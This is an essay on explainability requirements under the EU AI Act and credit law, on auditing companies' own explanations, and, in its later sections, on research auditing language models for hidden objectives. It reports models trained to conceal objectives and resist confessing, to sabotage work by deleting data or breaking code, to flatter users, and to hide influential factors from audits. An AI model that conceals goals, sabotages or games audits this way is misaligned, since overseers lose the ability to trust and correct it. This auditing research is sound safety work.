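Article 86 covers a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes credit scoring, so *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) treats the article as one that lenders must satisfy.

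Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. Its third paragraph limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide one, and Article 18 of the credit directive does. This argument is convincing for ordinary consumer credit, because an explanation of the assessment and its effect on the decision would contain nearly everything that Article 86 requires.

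But Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that another EU law gives the same right, so whether it applies can depend on the loan. For example, a loan officer might look at an AI score and then use real judgment to decide on a mortgage application. The credit directive excludes mortgages, and the GDPR's duty may not apply because the decision isn't solely automated. Article 86 could then give the applicant a right to an explanation, unless another EU rule already gives her an equivalent right.

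The dispute affects who gets an explanation more than what the explanation should contain. It would be odd for a consumer to get a faithful explanation under one law but have to accept an unfaithful one under another.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

None of these laws names an explanation method, and *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts disagree about whether the AI Act requires such methods. Sovrano and colleagues nevertheless tried to work out which methods would best serve the Act.

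They chose ten widely used methods that work with any type of model. A legal expert on the team then translated the Act's duties into properties, drawn from the survey by Chen, Subhash and colleagues:

| Property | Article 86 | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no irrelevant features | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Omits no relevant features | Required | Required | Required |
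| Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Within reason | Required |
| Stable | Required | Required | Required |
| Hard to manipulate | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Names few features | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Detailed | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Scope | One decision | Both | The whole model |

This is a reasonable reading, but it is still a reading. The text of Article 86 mentions neither stability nor manipulation.

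Each method then received a score from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced initial estimates, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. Within each group of properties (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), they calculated a weighted average:

w = Σ λ·score / Σ λ

Here the score is a fraction of 5, and λ is 1 for a required property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partly required one. The final result is the plain average of the groups. A method gets zero if it explains the wrong thing, such as single decisions when the law requires documentation of the whole model.

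Take SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, under Article 86. It scored 5 on both faithfulness properties that the article requires, which gives 1.00. It scored 4 on stability and on resistance to manipulation, which gives 0.80, and 3 on naming few features, which gives 0.60. The average is 0.80. The same calculation with the study's scores gives these results for some of the other methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Few features | Overall |
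|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors, which finds a short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP, which builds rules with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the other two groups of articles, with 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.76 for Article 11 and Annex IV. LIME, which did poorly here, also did poorly on complex models in the FinRegLab experiment.

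The exact ranking is less reliable. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the order of the methods didn't change. But they didn't vary the scores, which are expert opinions and less certain than the weights. DiCE scored 1 for stability because it starts its search at random and can return different counterfactuals on each run. If a lender made it return the same ones each time, and its stability score rose to 4, its overall result would be 0.80, the same as SHAP's.

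Another drawback of averaging is that a high score on one property can offset a low score on another. Anchors ranks second for Article 86 because its explanations are so short, despite the lowest possible score for stability. A short explanation is still flawed if it changes from one run to the next. Setting a minimum for each property would fit the law better than averaging, since the study itself marks these properties as required.

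SHAP's full score for faithfulness is also too high. In the credit example from Shanklin and colleagues, the two factors that the applicant most needed to know about did not have the largest Shapley values, because they only mattered together. The researchers describe their results as indicators for choosing a method, not as proof of compliance.

The scoring also did not include helping the person contest the decision, the purpose that the CJEU put first. Krutský and colleagues come closer to addressing this purpose. They consider faithfulness essential for every reader, and say that an explanation for the person affected should also be intuitive and indicate what would change the decision.

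### The objection that the law needs a justification

Górski thinks the search for the best explanation tool starts from the wrong question. An explanation describes how a system reached its result, and a justification gives reasons the result was right. Philosophers of science make the same distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. A chemist may think of a hypothesis in a dream, but other chemists will judge it by the evidence.

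Courts work in the same way, he argues. The parties expect a judgment to give the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them, not to report the judge's mood or the firing of her neurons. A judge who relies on an expert can't justify her decision merely by saying that the expert had decided, and a bank should not be able to justify its decision merely by citing a credit score either.

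On this view, even a perfectly faithful attribution can be inadequate for the applicant. Suppose it correctly shows that her age of 55 contributed 40 percent of the refusal. She still doesn't know why age should count, whether the bank may use it or what she could say in reply. Górski calls such technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance that gives the consumer nothing she can act on. He cites studies in which lawyers saw highlights on the passages that had most influenced a model and did not know what to make of them.

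The credit directive supports his objection, because it requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. Under European data protection guidelines, a company should also say why it considers the data relevant. An account of the model's workings alone, however well written, would therefore omit something the law requires.

A justification need not have anything to do with the decision. Suppose a model rejects an applicant mainly because of her postcode, and an employee then writes her a letter about her existing debts. The debts are real, and a cautious lender might well refuse her because of them, which makes the letter plausible and therefore more dangerous. If she proves that the debts are paid, she has refuted the letter but not the actual reason for the refusal. She will also never learn that her postcode was used, which might have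 been her best argument.

The comparison with judges fails here. An appeal court can overturn a judgment whose written reasons are bad, whatever the judge was thinking, but refuting a lender's letter doesn't change the lender's model. The letter would have a similar effect only if the lender had to decide again on the reasons it had given, and withdraw the refusal if those reasons didn't justify it. The directive's right to a review could work like this, but its text does not say that the reviewer must ignore the score.

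Górski accepts part of this reply. He writes that consumers need the arguments to challenge a decision, and he lists discovering that a model discriminates by age as one of the benefits of explanation. He proposes that in future language models write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, constrained by a layer of logical rules. He acknowledges that language models can present false information as fact. They are also very good at producing plausible reasons for almost anything, so such a system would need a strict check that the scoring model used each reason given.

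A lender has to explain faithfully which factors led to its decision and then justify using those same factors, because the applicant can only judge the factors she knows about. If her postcode led to the refusal, the lender should say so and then defend the use of postcodes. She can judge that defence against the credit directive, which requires the information to be relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate, and to concern her financial and economic circumstances. The information must not come from social networks.

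### Criteria for an explanation that supports a challenge

The explanation must first match the decision. A reviewer can work out what result the data and procedure described by the company imply, then compare it with the actual result. By the Vienna court's account, the information given to CK would have failed this test because it implied good credit standing, contrary to the actual result. The test requires no explanation tool and catches the crudest failures.

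Omissions from an explanation are harder to detect than surplus items. The sufficiency test for an American credit notice also works here, with a narrowly approved customer as the reference profile. Omissions are also worse for an applicant who wants to challenge the decision, because she can ignore an irrelevant item but can't object to one she doesn't know about.

The explanation should also give the values the company used, including those she can't change herself, and show how the result would differ if they were different. If it says "one year at your current address" instead of just "address history", she can notice that the company has missed a move or confused her with somebody else. Next to each item, the company should state why it considers the item relevant to repayment, which is the part Górski is right to demand.

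An explanation needs to stay stable mainly between the time the applicant receives it and the review of the decision. If the lender retrains its model before the review, it can answer an objection with a new reason, and the applicant has to start again. The lender should therefore keep the version of the model and the data it used, and review the original decision before making another one. This record also lets an authority or court rerun the calculation when the lender claims a trade secret.

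An experiment could test whether people can use the explanation. Researchers would give volunteers the files and explanations of invented applicants, and plant a problem in some of them, such as a stranger's debt or information from a social network. A control group would receive only the refusal and the file. The researchers would count how many volunteers in each group find the problem and object to it, and how many object where nothing is wrong. If the explanation doesn't help people find more of the planted problems, it has failed at the purpose the CJEU gave it, even if it scores well on faithfulness.

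## Audits of a company that supplies its own explanations

The information that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK apparently described a different calculation from the one behind her refusal, and it took her years of litigation to establish this. An auditor who relies on a company's own explanations has the same problem with thousands of decisions. The company usually chooses the model, the explanation tool and the tool's settings, and it benefits if the result looks good. It can influence that result without lying. For example, a bank could try three tools and file the genuine output of a respected one because it gave the least embarrassing reasons.

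### Why the company has so much choice

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this freedom makes such explanations pointless or even harmful when the two sides have opposing interests. A company that builds a skin cancer detector wants doctors to understand it, so it looks for the most informative explanation. A bank that refuses a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it prefers one she can't contest. The argument concerns explanations of single decisions that tools such as SHAP, LIME or counterfactual search compute after the fact.

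Explanations from a company with a conflict of interest could still be useful if auditors could check them, just as they check a company's own financial accounts against invoices and bank balances. Bordt and colleagues mainly argue that explanations have nothing comparable to check against. Even an expert with full access to a complicated model could not find the one true reason for a refusal, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide the result among the features, so every tool has to add its own assumptions. In one demonstration, Bordt and colleagues applied four tools to the same person and the same 12-feature model. One version of SHAP gave the first feature a large role, while DiCE, a counterfactual tool, ranked the ninth feature highest.

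They identify four choices that let a company influence its explanations: the explanation tool, its parameters, the reference data, and the exact shape of the boundary between the model's approvals and refusals. They also cite repeated demonstrations that people can deliberately manipulate explanation tools, but their argument does not depend on anyone doing so.

The argument is convincing when a company can choose its explanation after seeing the alternatives, but weaker when someone else has set the claim and the method beforehand. "Income was the main reason" is ambiguous, but "the model still refuses if we keep these two factors and set the others to the reference values" is either true or false. An auditor who fixes the tool, its parameters and the reference data in advance removes three of the company's four choices. The company still chooses the model, and two equally accurate models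 can have different explanations.

Bordt and colleagues also observe that a company loses trust by giving a false explanation only if the two sides keep dealing with each other and somebody can test the explanation. A refused applicant rarely deals with the company again, but an auditor who returns every year can give it a reason to be truthful. Because the auditor lacks the resources to check everything, the company's incentives depend on how the auditor chooses what to check.

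### Checking the factors that the company reports

An auditor who checks the factors that a company calls important may never check a factor that the company reports as unimportant. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for language models that rate the importance of their own inputs.

The model answers a question and gives each factor j an importance p between 0 and 1. To check a factor, the auditor replaces it n times with random alternatives and counts how often the answer changes. The factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that a replacement changes the answer. The model's penalty is the squared gap between its report and the share of replacements that changed the answer. For a factor that the auditor checks, the expected penalty is

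(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first term is zero if the report is true. The second is noise from testing only n replacements, and even a truthful model has to pay it. If the auditor picks factors without looking at the report, the model can't affect the noise, so telling the truth is its best strategy. But suppose the auditor has a budget of k checks and divides it in proportion to reported importance:

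checks of factor j = k · pⱼ / Σp

The model can now avoid the noise by reporting zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a truthful report is no longer the unique best one when at least two factors have an influence strictly between 0 and 1.

Their remedy is to set aside a share α of the budget and spread it evenly over all m factors, whatever the report says:

checks of factor j = α · k/m + (1 − α) · k · pⱼ / Σp

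Truth then beats reporting zero for everything if

α > 1/(1 + B), where B = (ΣΔ · ΣΔ²) / (m · Σ[Δ · Δ(1 − Δ)/n])

Suppose a lender's language model assesses applications on four factors. Replacing the missed payments changes its answer 80 percent of the time, and so does replacing the postcode. Employment and loan purpose have no influence. The auditor checks one factor per application, with three replacements. A truthful report on missed payments or postcode then costs 0.8 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.053 when the auditor checks that factor, and a report of zero costs 0.64 more. The expected penalties per application are:

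| Share of checks made regardless of the report | Truthful report | Hides both factors | Hides only the postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.053 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.051 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| 20% | 0.048 | 0.069 | 0.080 |
| 100% | 0.027 | 0.347 | 0.187 |

With no reserved checks, the lender gets the lowest penalty by hiding everything. A real auditor would be suspicious of a report in which no feature mattered, but the lender could avoid this by giving loan purpose an importance of 0.01. The whole budget would then go to checking loan purpose, and the penalty would be 0.0001.

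Reserving 10 percent is not enough here, because the threshold is 14.3 percent. Using ten replacements per check instead of three lowers the threshold to 4.8 percent, so more careful checks reduce the number of random checks the auditor needs.

The last column is the most relevant to discrimination. Without reserved checks, hiding only the postcode carries the same penalty as telling the truth, so any outside reason to hide it would be enough to make hiding it the better choice. With 10 percent reserved, the penalty for hiding it is 0.016 higher. This may not deter a lender that fears a lawsuit over its use of postcodes. The theorem assumes that the reporter cares only about its score, so a regulator would have to make the added penalty larger than whatever the company gains by hiding the factor.

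### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues used five language models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model answered 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: BBQ (social stereotypes), GSM8K (school mathematics), HotpotQA (questions on a set of ten paragraphs) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions with a list of facts). Checking every factor with three replacements took about 70,000 model calls.

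The researchers used the measured influences to calculate what a reporter that always maximises its score would do. When checks followed the report, this simulated reporter set 36.9 percent of the factors to zero and reported the other 63.1 percent truthfully. When the researchers added a bonus for reported factors, it exaggerated exactly 63.1 percent of them, which suggests that the factors it had reported truthfully were those with no influence. If so, it had hidden practically everything that mattered. When the checks ignored the report, it reported every factor truthfully, and with 10 percent of the checks reserved it did so about 98 percent of the time. Two other standard scoring rules gave the same pattern, so the problem is how the auditor chooses the checks, not the formula for the penalty.

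The real language models were less strategic. When the researchers showed them the expected reward for each possible report, they almost always switched between hiding and reporting truthfully as the audit rule changed. They adapted much less when they saw only a description of the rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their behaviour shifted in the predicted direction. These results are weak evidence that current models game audits unprompted. A company has staff who can calculate the expected rewards, so the incentive may affect its behaviour more, but nobody has tested this with companies.

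The checks can also mislead. In one BBQ question, Helen does badly on the mathematics in a job interview and John does well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered that John is good at mathematics and gave gender an importance of zero, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the gender factor. The researchers treat this as a hidden reliance on gender, but their method swaps attributes between the two people, and if the names were swapped too, the correct answer would also have changed. Replacing one factor at a time also can't detect factors that matter only together. An auditor should therefore check how a replacement changed the case before accusing anyone of hiding a reason.

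### What access lets an auditor recompute

None of these checks is possible unless the auditor can run the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (sending inputs and seeing outputs), grey-box access (some internal information as well), white-box access (everything inside the model) and outside-the-box access (data, documents and other information about how the company built and uses it). For explanations, the practical differences are roughly these:

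| What the auditor has | Tests of an explanation it permits |
|---|---|
| Logs of past decisions | Whether the named factors were inputs, and whether the explanation matches the recorded result |
| Queries to the live system | Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, if the system returns scores; if it returns only decisions, whether the decision changes |
| Queries to a frozen copy | The same tests on the version that made the decision, plus repeated runs to measure stability |
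| Weights and internal values | Attributions based on slopes, and whether the model's internal computation runs through the stated reason |
| Reference and training data | Whether the company's own attributions come out the same with its own comparison cases |

An auditor who has the model's weights still needs the item in the last row. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access typically excludes the training data. If the company's SHAP values compare each applicant with a sample of that data, an auditor with a complete copy of the model can't reproduce them without the sample.

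The same paper argues that queries are the minimum for an audit because they provide concrete evidence about the particular system and work for any type of model. It also says that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the auditor is querying the same system that customers face. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* asks how an auditor could know that the company is complying in good faith, and proposes algorithms to detect attacks on query-based explanation tools. A simpler check is to send the inputs from logged decisions to the copy that the company has provided and see whether the results match. This works only if the logs are genuine, so the auditor should also collect some decisions from customers.

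Casper and colleagues object more broadly to audits that rely only on queries. There are too many possible inputs to try, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer that knows the test can change the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. A company being audited evidently has an interest in how much access the auditor gets, as well as in the explanation.

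Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room under legal obligations. They also want every audit to disclose what access the auditor had.

Access to the weights is probably not the priority in an audit of a credit model with a few dozen features. The tests of notices and bank files described earlier need only the reference data, the logs and a frozen copy of the model that returns scores. Weights matter more when the claim is about what happens inside the model, as it often is with language models.

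### How long a finding lasts

A company that buys a language model as a service may have no frozen copy to give an auditor. The provider can change the model without changing its name, and the company and the auditor may not notice. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how quickly this can make an audit out of date. Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in a startup and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. The tests ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. The audit covered outcomes, not explanations, but explanations depend on the same model.

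Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its original name and through the same service a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts. Founders from elite universities received 0.47 standard deviations more money than the others in 2025 and 0.37 more in 2026. An advantage for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. The nine measured effects had changed significantly as a group (p = 0.005), though none had individually in the stricter test, which allows for differences between founder names. The 2025 responses do not record which model answered, and nobody can tell from the outputs whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

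The preference for elite universities persisted in all 16 runs of the models on the main pitch, but its form changed. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor did so 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in amounts shrank from about 30,000 to 9,000 euros. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

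This suggests that evidence about explanations goes out of date sooner than evidence about outcomes. The finding that the model favours elite founders still held after the change at DeepSeek, but a finding about how it favours them would not have. Facchini proposes auditing a provider's successive models together, because a bias they share will outlast any one of them. Auditing them together is sensible for outcomes, but it can't certify an explanation, because an explanation is a claim about one model.

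An auditor also cannot count on being told when a model changes. In the documents that Facchini reviewed, promised notice periods ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice for models of the relevant kind but gave only three months, though OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

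Facchini therefore wants a new audit whenever the model changes, and wants every response to identify the version that produced it. Identifying the version is useful but not enough. Over five weeks, the elite premium in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 while the version name in its responses stayed the same. The measurement was repeated only once, so nobody can tell whether the model had changed or its results vary that much between runs.

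An audit finding about explanations should therefore name the model version, the tool, its settings and the reference data, and it should lapse when any of them changes. The auditor should also keep a set of test cases and rerun both the decisions and the explanations on them. If the results differ by more than they did between repeated runs on the day of the audit, the finding no longer holds, even if the version name is the same. The same condition should apply to a company that runs its own model, because although it can keep the old version, it could also install a new one the day after the auditor leaves.

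### Audits that do not rely on the company's explanation

Bordt and colleagues think an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually do better to test the decisions directly. This is largely right for discrimination. An auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in a protected characteristic, or compare approval rates between groups, and the company's choice of explanation tool doesn't affect either test. The FinRegLab study also found fairer credit models through automated searches that needed no explanations.

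Outcome tests can't show whether a refused applicant received the true reasons, which American and European law both require. Casper and colleagues warn that a system may pass simple statistical tests of discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and the bias may then appear in cases the auditor did not try. The auditor also still has to choose which outcome to test, as the DeepSeek example shows.

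A stricter option is to require models that people can understand without a separate tool, such as short decision trees or scorecards. If society is unwilling to give companies any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to banning black-box models in favour of interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. An auditor can then read the rule itself, and the company can't hide a factor by choosing a different explanation tool. Interpretable models may be less accurate, however. The complex models in the FinRegLab study predicted defaults better than the logistic regression, though they also used far more features.

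Even with an interpretable model, the principal reasons depend on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. A readable rule can also contain a postcode that stands in for race. Claims that a model is interpretable need checking too. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, note that researchers have often proposed models as interpretable by design, and others have later found the models' explanations unfaithful.

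Seth and Sankarapu propose keeping the explanations and standardising the metrics that evaluate them. At present a company can adjust a metric's settings until its explanations score well, or adjust the explanations to suit the metric. They want "tamper-proof" metrics, whose results nobody can manipulate through such settings. They would combine core benchmarks for properties such as faithfulness and robustness with expert judgement and extra metrics for each industry. Sankarapu co-developed DL-Backtrace, an explanation method that the paper mentions favourably, so he has some stake in how a standard would turn out.

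The paper calls for tamper-proof metrics but does not supply one, and its definition of tamper-proof may be impossible to meet. Every test of faithfulness has to replace or remove something, and the result depends on what the tester puts in its place. A standard can't eliminate these choices, but it can prevent the company from making them. A regulator could prescribe the reference data and the replacements, keep the test cases secret until the day of the audit, and change them each time. This would make it harder for companies to prepare explanations just for the test. The regulator would first have to decide what the explanation must establish.

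## Audits of language models for hidden objectives

Even a regulator that sets every detail of a test can't check the auditor's conclusion against a known answer. If an audit of a real model finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a problem. Researchers who study language models address this by training a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The researchers can then mark each answer right or wrong. They can also give an explanation tool to only some of the auditors, to test whether it helps them find what was hidden.

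Researchers call the trained model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study, and the exercise an auditing game.

### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) describes an influential early auditing game run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. The model in the game had a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, whether or not this made the answers better. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal this objective, so auditors couldn't discover it just by asking.

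*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in an auditing game found the model's hidden objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it by inspecting the output of a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques in the game. Another was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model that hides something when it answers may reveal it when writing as someone else.

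The result shows that auditors can find a model's hidden objective. One model and four teams are too few to estimate how much any single tool contributed, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Anthropic therefore moved on to automated auditors, which it described later in 2025 in *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An automated auditor is a language model that questions the target model, uses tools and reports what it finds, and researchers can run it as often as they like.

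### What a sparse autoencoder shows

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Single numbers in the list rarely mean anything on their own, because the model uses each of them for many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that approximates the list as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

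x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at this token. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises the use of many features, so nearly all the strengths are zero. A language model then reads the texts in which each feature is strongest and gives the feature a label. The auditor sees a short list of labels for each token, such as "AI regulation" and "criticism of government".

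The numbers show which patterns are present at one point in the computation. They look like a feature attribution but don't measure influence on the output, since a pattern can be present without affecting the answer. A pattern's label may also be wrong, and the sum of the patterns leaves out part of the activation.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, one quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. The milder form of this second training shows the model only answers that do not reveal the behaviour,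 and the stricter form also penalises confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two teaching methods and the two forms of training against confession produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times under each of 13 conditions.

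| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing from a forced opening, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester of model behaviour | 30.9% |
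| Steering, which alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the target model to produce a lot of text under unusual conditions, up to 100 samples at a time. The agent reads this text without any explanation from the tools. Some of their advantage may come from the volume of text, since tool output didn't count towards the 25,000-token limit.

Five of the tools read or altered the target's activations, and their value depended on the target's training. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stricter training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any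 type of model. The tools therefore helped least on models that were good at concealment, where auditors most need help.

### Evidence that the auditor fails to use

A tool can produce the right evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue. The auditing agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never gave the model an impossible task.

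In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these audits went on to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the hidden behaviour. Steering towards honesty was worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

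A sparse autoencoder did help in one case. Some models gave answers sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But two of the tools that used a second model to write the prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 audits, so the autoencoder wasn't necessary to find the bias.

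These results come from a fairly small auditing model, and a better one might use the same evidence well. Still, anyone evaluating explanations would have overrated these tools by checking only whether the right clue appeared in the output.

### False findings

AuditBench gives full marks to an agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one, so a tool that suggests many plausible faults can look better than it is. Every target model also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark could not test whether agents report one where none exists. Wrong guesses are hard to count, though, because Llama has quirks of its own, and a guess that misses the planted behaviour may still be true.

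*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of both saboteurs and innocent models. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. They used Petri to test each model in about 2,100 conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

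He classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would do about once in 32 attempts. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model. He could still have had considerable suspicion of a benign model under that limit, and he had found one giving a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring.

By itself, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single conversations usually described the sabotage correctly, but it left out this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other bad behaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have succeeded without him if they had compared the saboteurs with the production version of Sonnet 4.5, which behaves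 much better. But the two benign models also scored significantly worse than the production version, so that comparison could have wrongly identified them as saboteurs too.

This is good evidence about one practical procedure, but the task was easy in an important way, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide and some of them stated their intentions in their written reasoning. The game also didn't compare results with and without an explanation tool, so it shows how to count false findings but not how much an explanation helps.

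### Whether repeated audits agree

The same agent with the same autoencoder succeeded in half of its audits of the model that opposed AI regulation. Two such audits would give different results half the time. Four would have a 94 percent chance of finding the behaviour at least once, but would also produce up to 40 guesses that someone would have to check.

An auditor can also reach the same verdict every time for different reasons. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, studied language models that judge whether a text follows its instructions. The texts were performance reviews and career statements for invented employees. Four judge models assessed each text 90 times, on settings meant to minimise randomness, and gave a verdict and a justification each time. The verdicts agreed in more than 99 percent of cases. Shergadwala measured the stability of the reasons as

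R = (runs that give the most common reason / all runs) × 100

R was only 19 when the judges had to decide whether a review had at most 200 words. They kept giving the same verdict but reported different word counts. Since a text has only one correct count, roughly four-fifths of the counts must have been wrong. R was above 90 when the judges had to find particular items in the text, such as the employee's skills.

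Reasons can vary between runs and still be correct. R was 35 for the question of whether a career statement was action-oriented, partly because the judges quoted different words as examples. A text can contain several good examples, so these answers may all be right. The word counts are worse because they contradict one another. An auditor should check whether the reasons from repeated runs could all be true, as well as how often they match. Shergadwala tested compliance with instructions and used older models, so the percentages may not apply to searches for hidden objectives. But a company that files only one automated audit report has shown neither kind of stability, however confident the report's justification is.

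### Planted behaviour and the natural kind

All these games rely on the assumption that a planted behaviour resembles one that arises in ordinary training. If planted behaviours are easier to find, a tool's success in a game is weak evidence that it would work in a real audit. A tool that fails in a game may still be worth testing again if planted behaviours are harder to find.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects whether auditing tools can find it. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to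 another.

The most realistic training method, which built the quirk into the data of a normal training stage, often produced the models whose quirks were hardest to identify. Distillation, in which a new model learns only from the answers of a model that already has the quirk, often did the same. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 percent in the distilled ones. The tools worked best when they could compare the model with its earlier version, which an outside auditor may not have.

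This suggests that the usual games are too easy, but poor training can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reanalysed 19 of the models with these quirks using the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. The quirk was easier to read in models that had kept more of the original model's abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 for general knowledge and 0.61 for the quality of conversation. Damage from training may make a model harder to read, but with only 19 models and several differences between them, the correlations don't establish a cause. Szablewski and colleagues also found that the logit lens was an exception to their result about realistic training. Together, the two papers show that the way a quirk is planted can make it either easier or harder to find, so a result from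 one method of planting shouldn't count for much.

A more direct answer is to study behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an automated investigator search ordinary conversations for unexpected responses and then edit the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator traced the error to the names of the function's parameters, "max" and "min". When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

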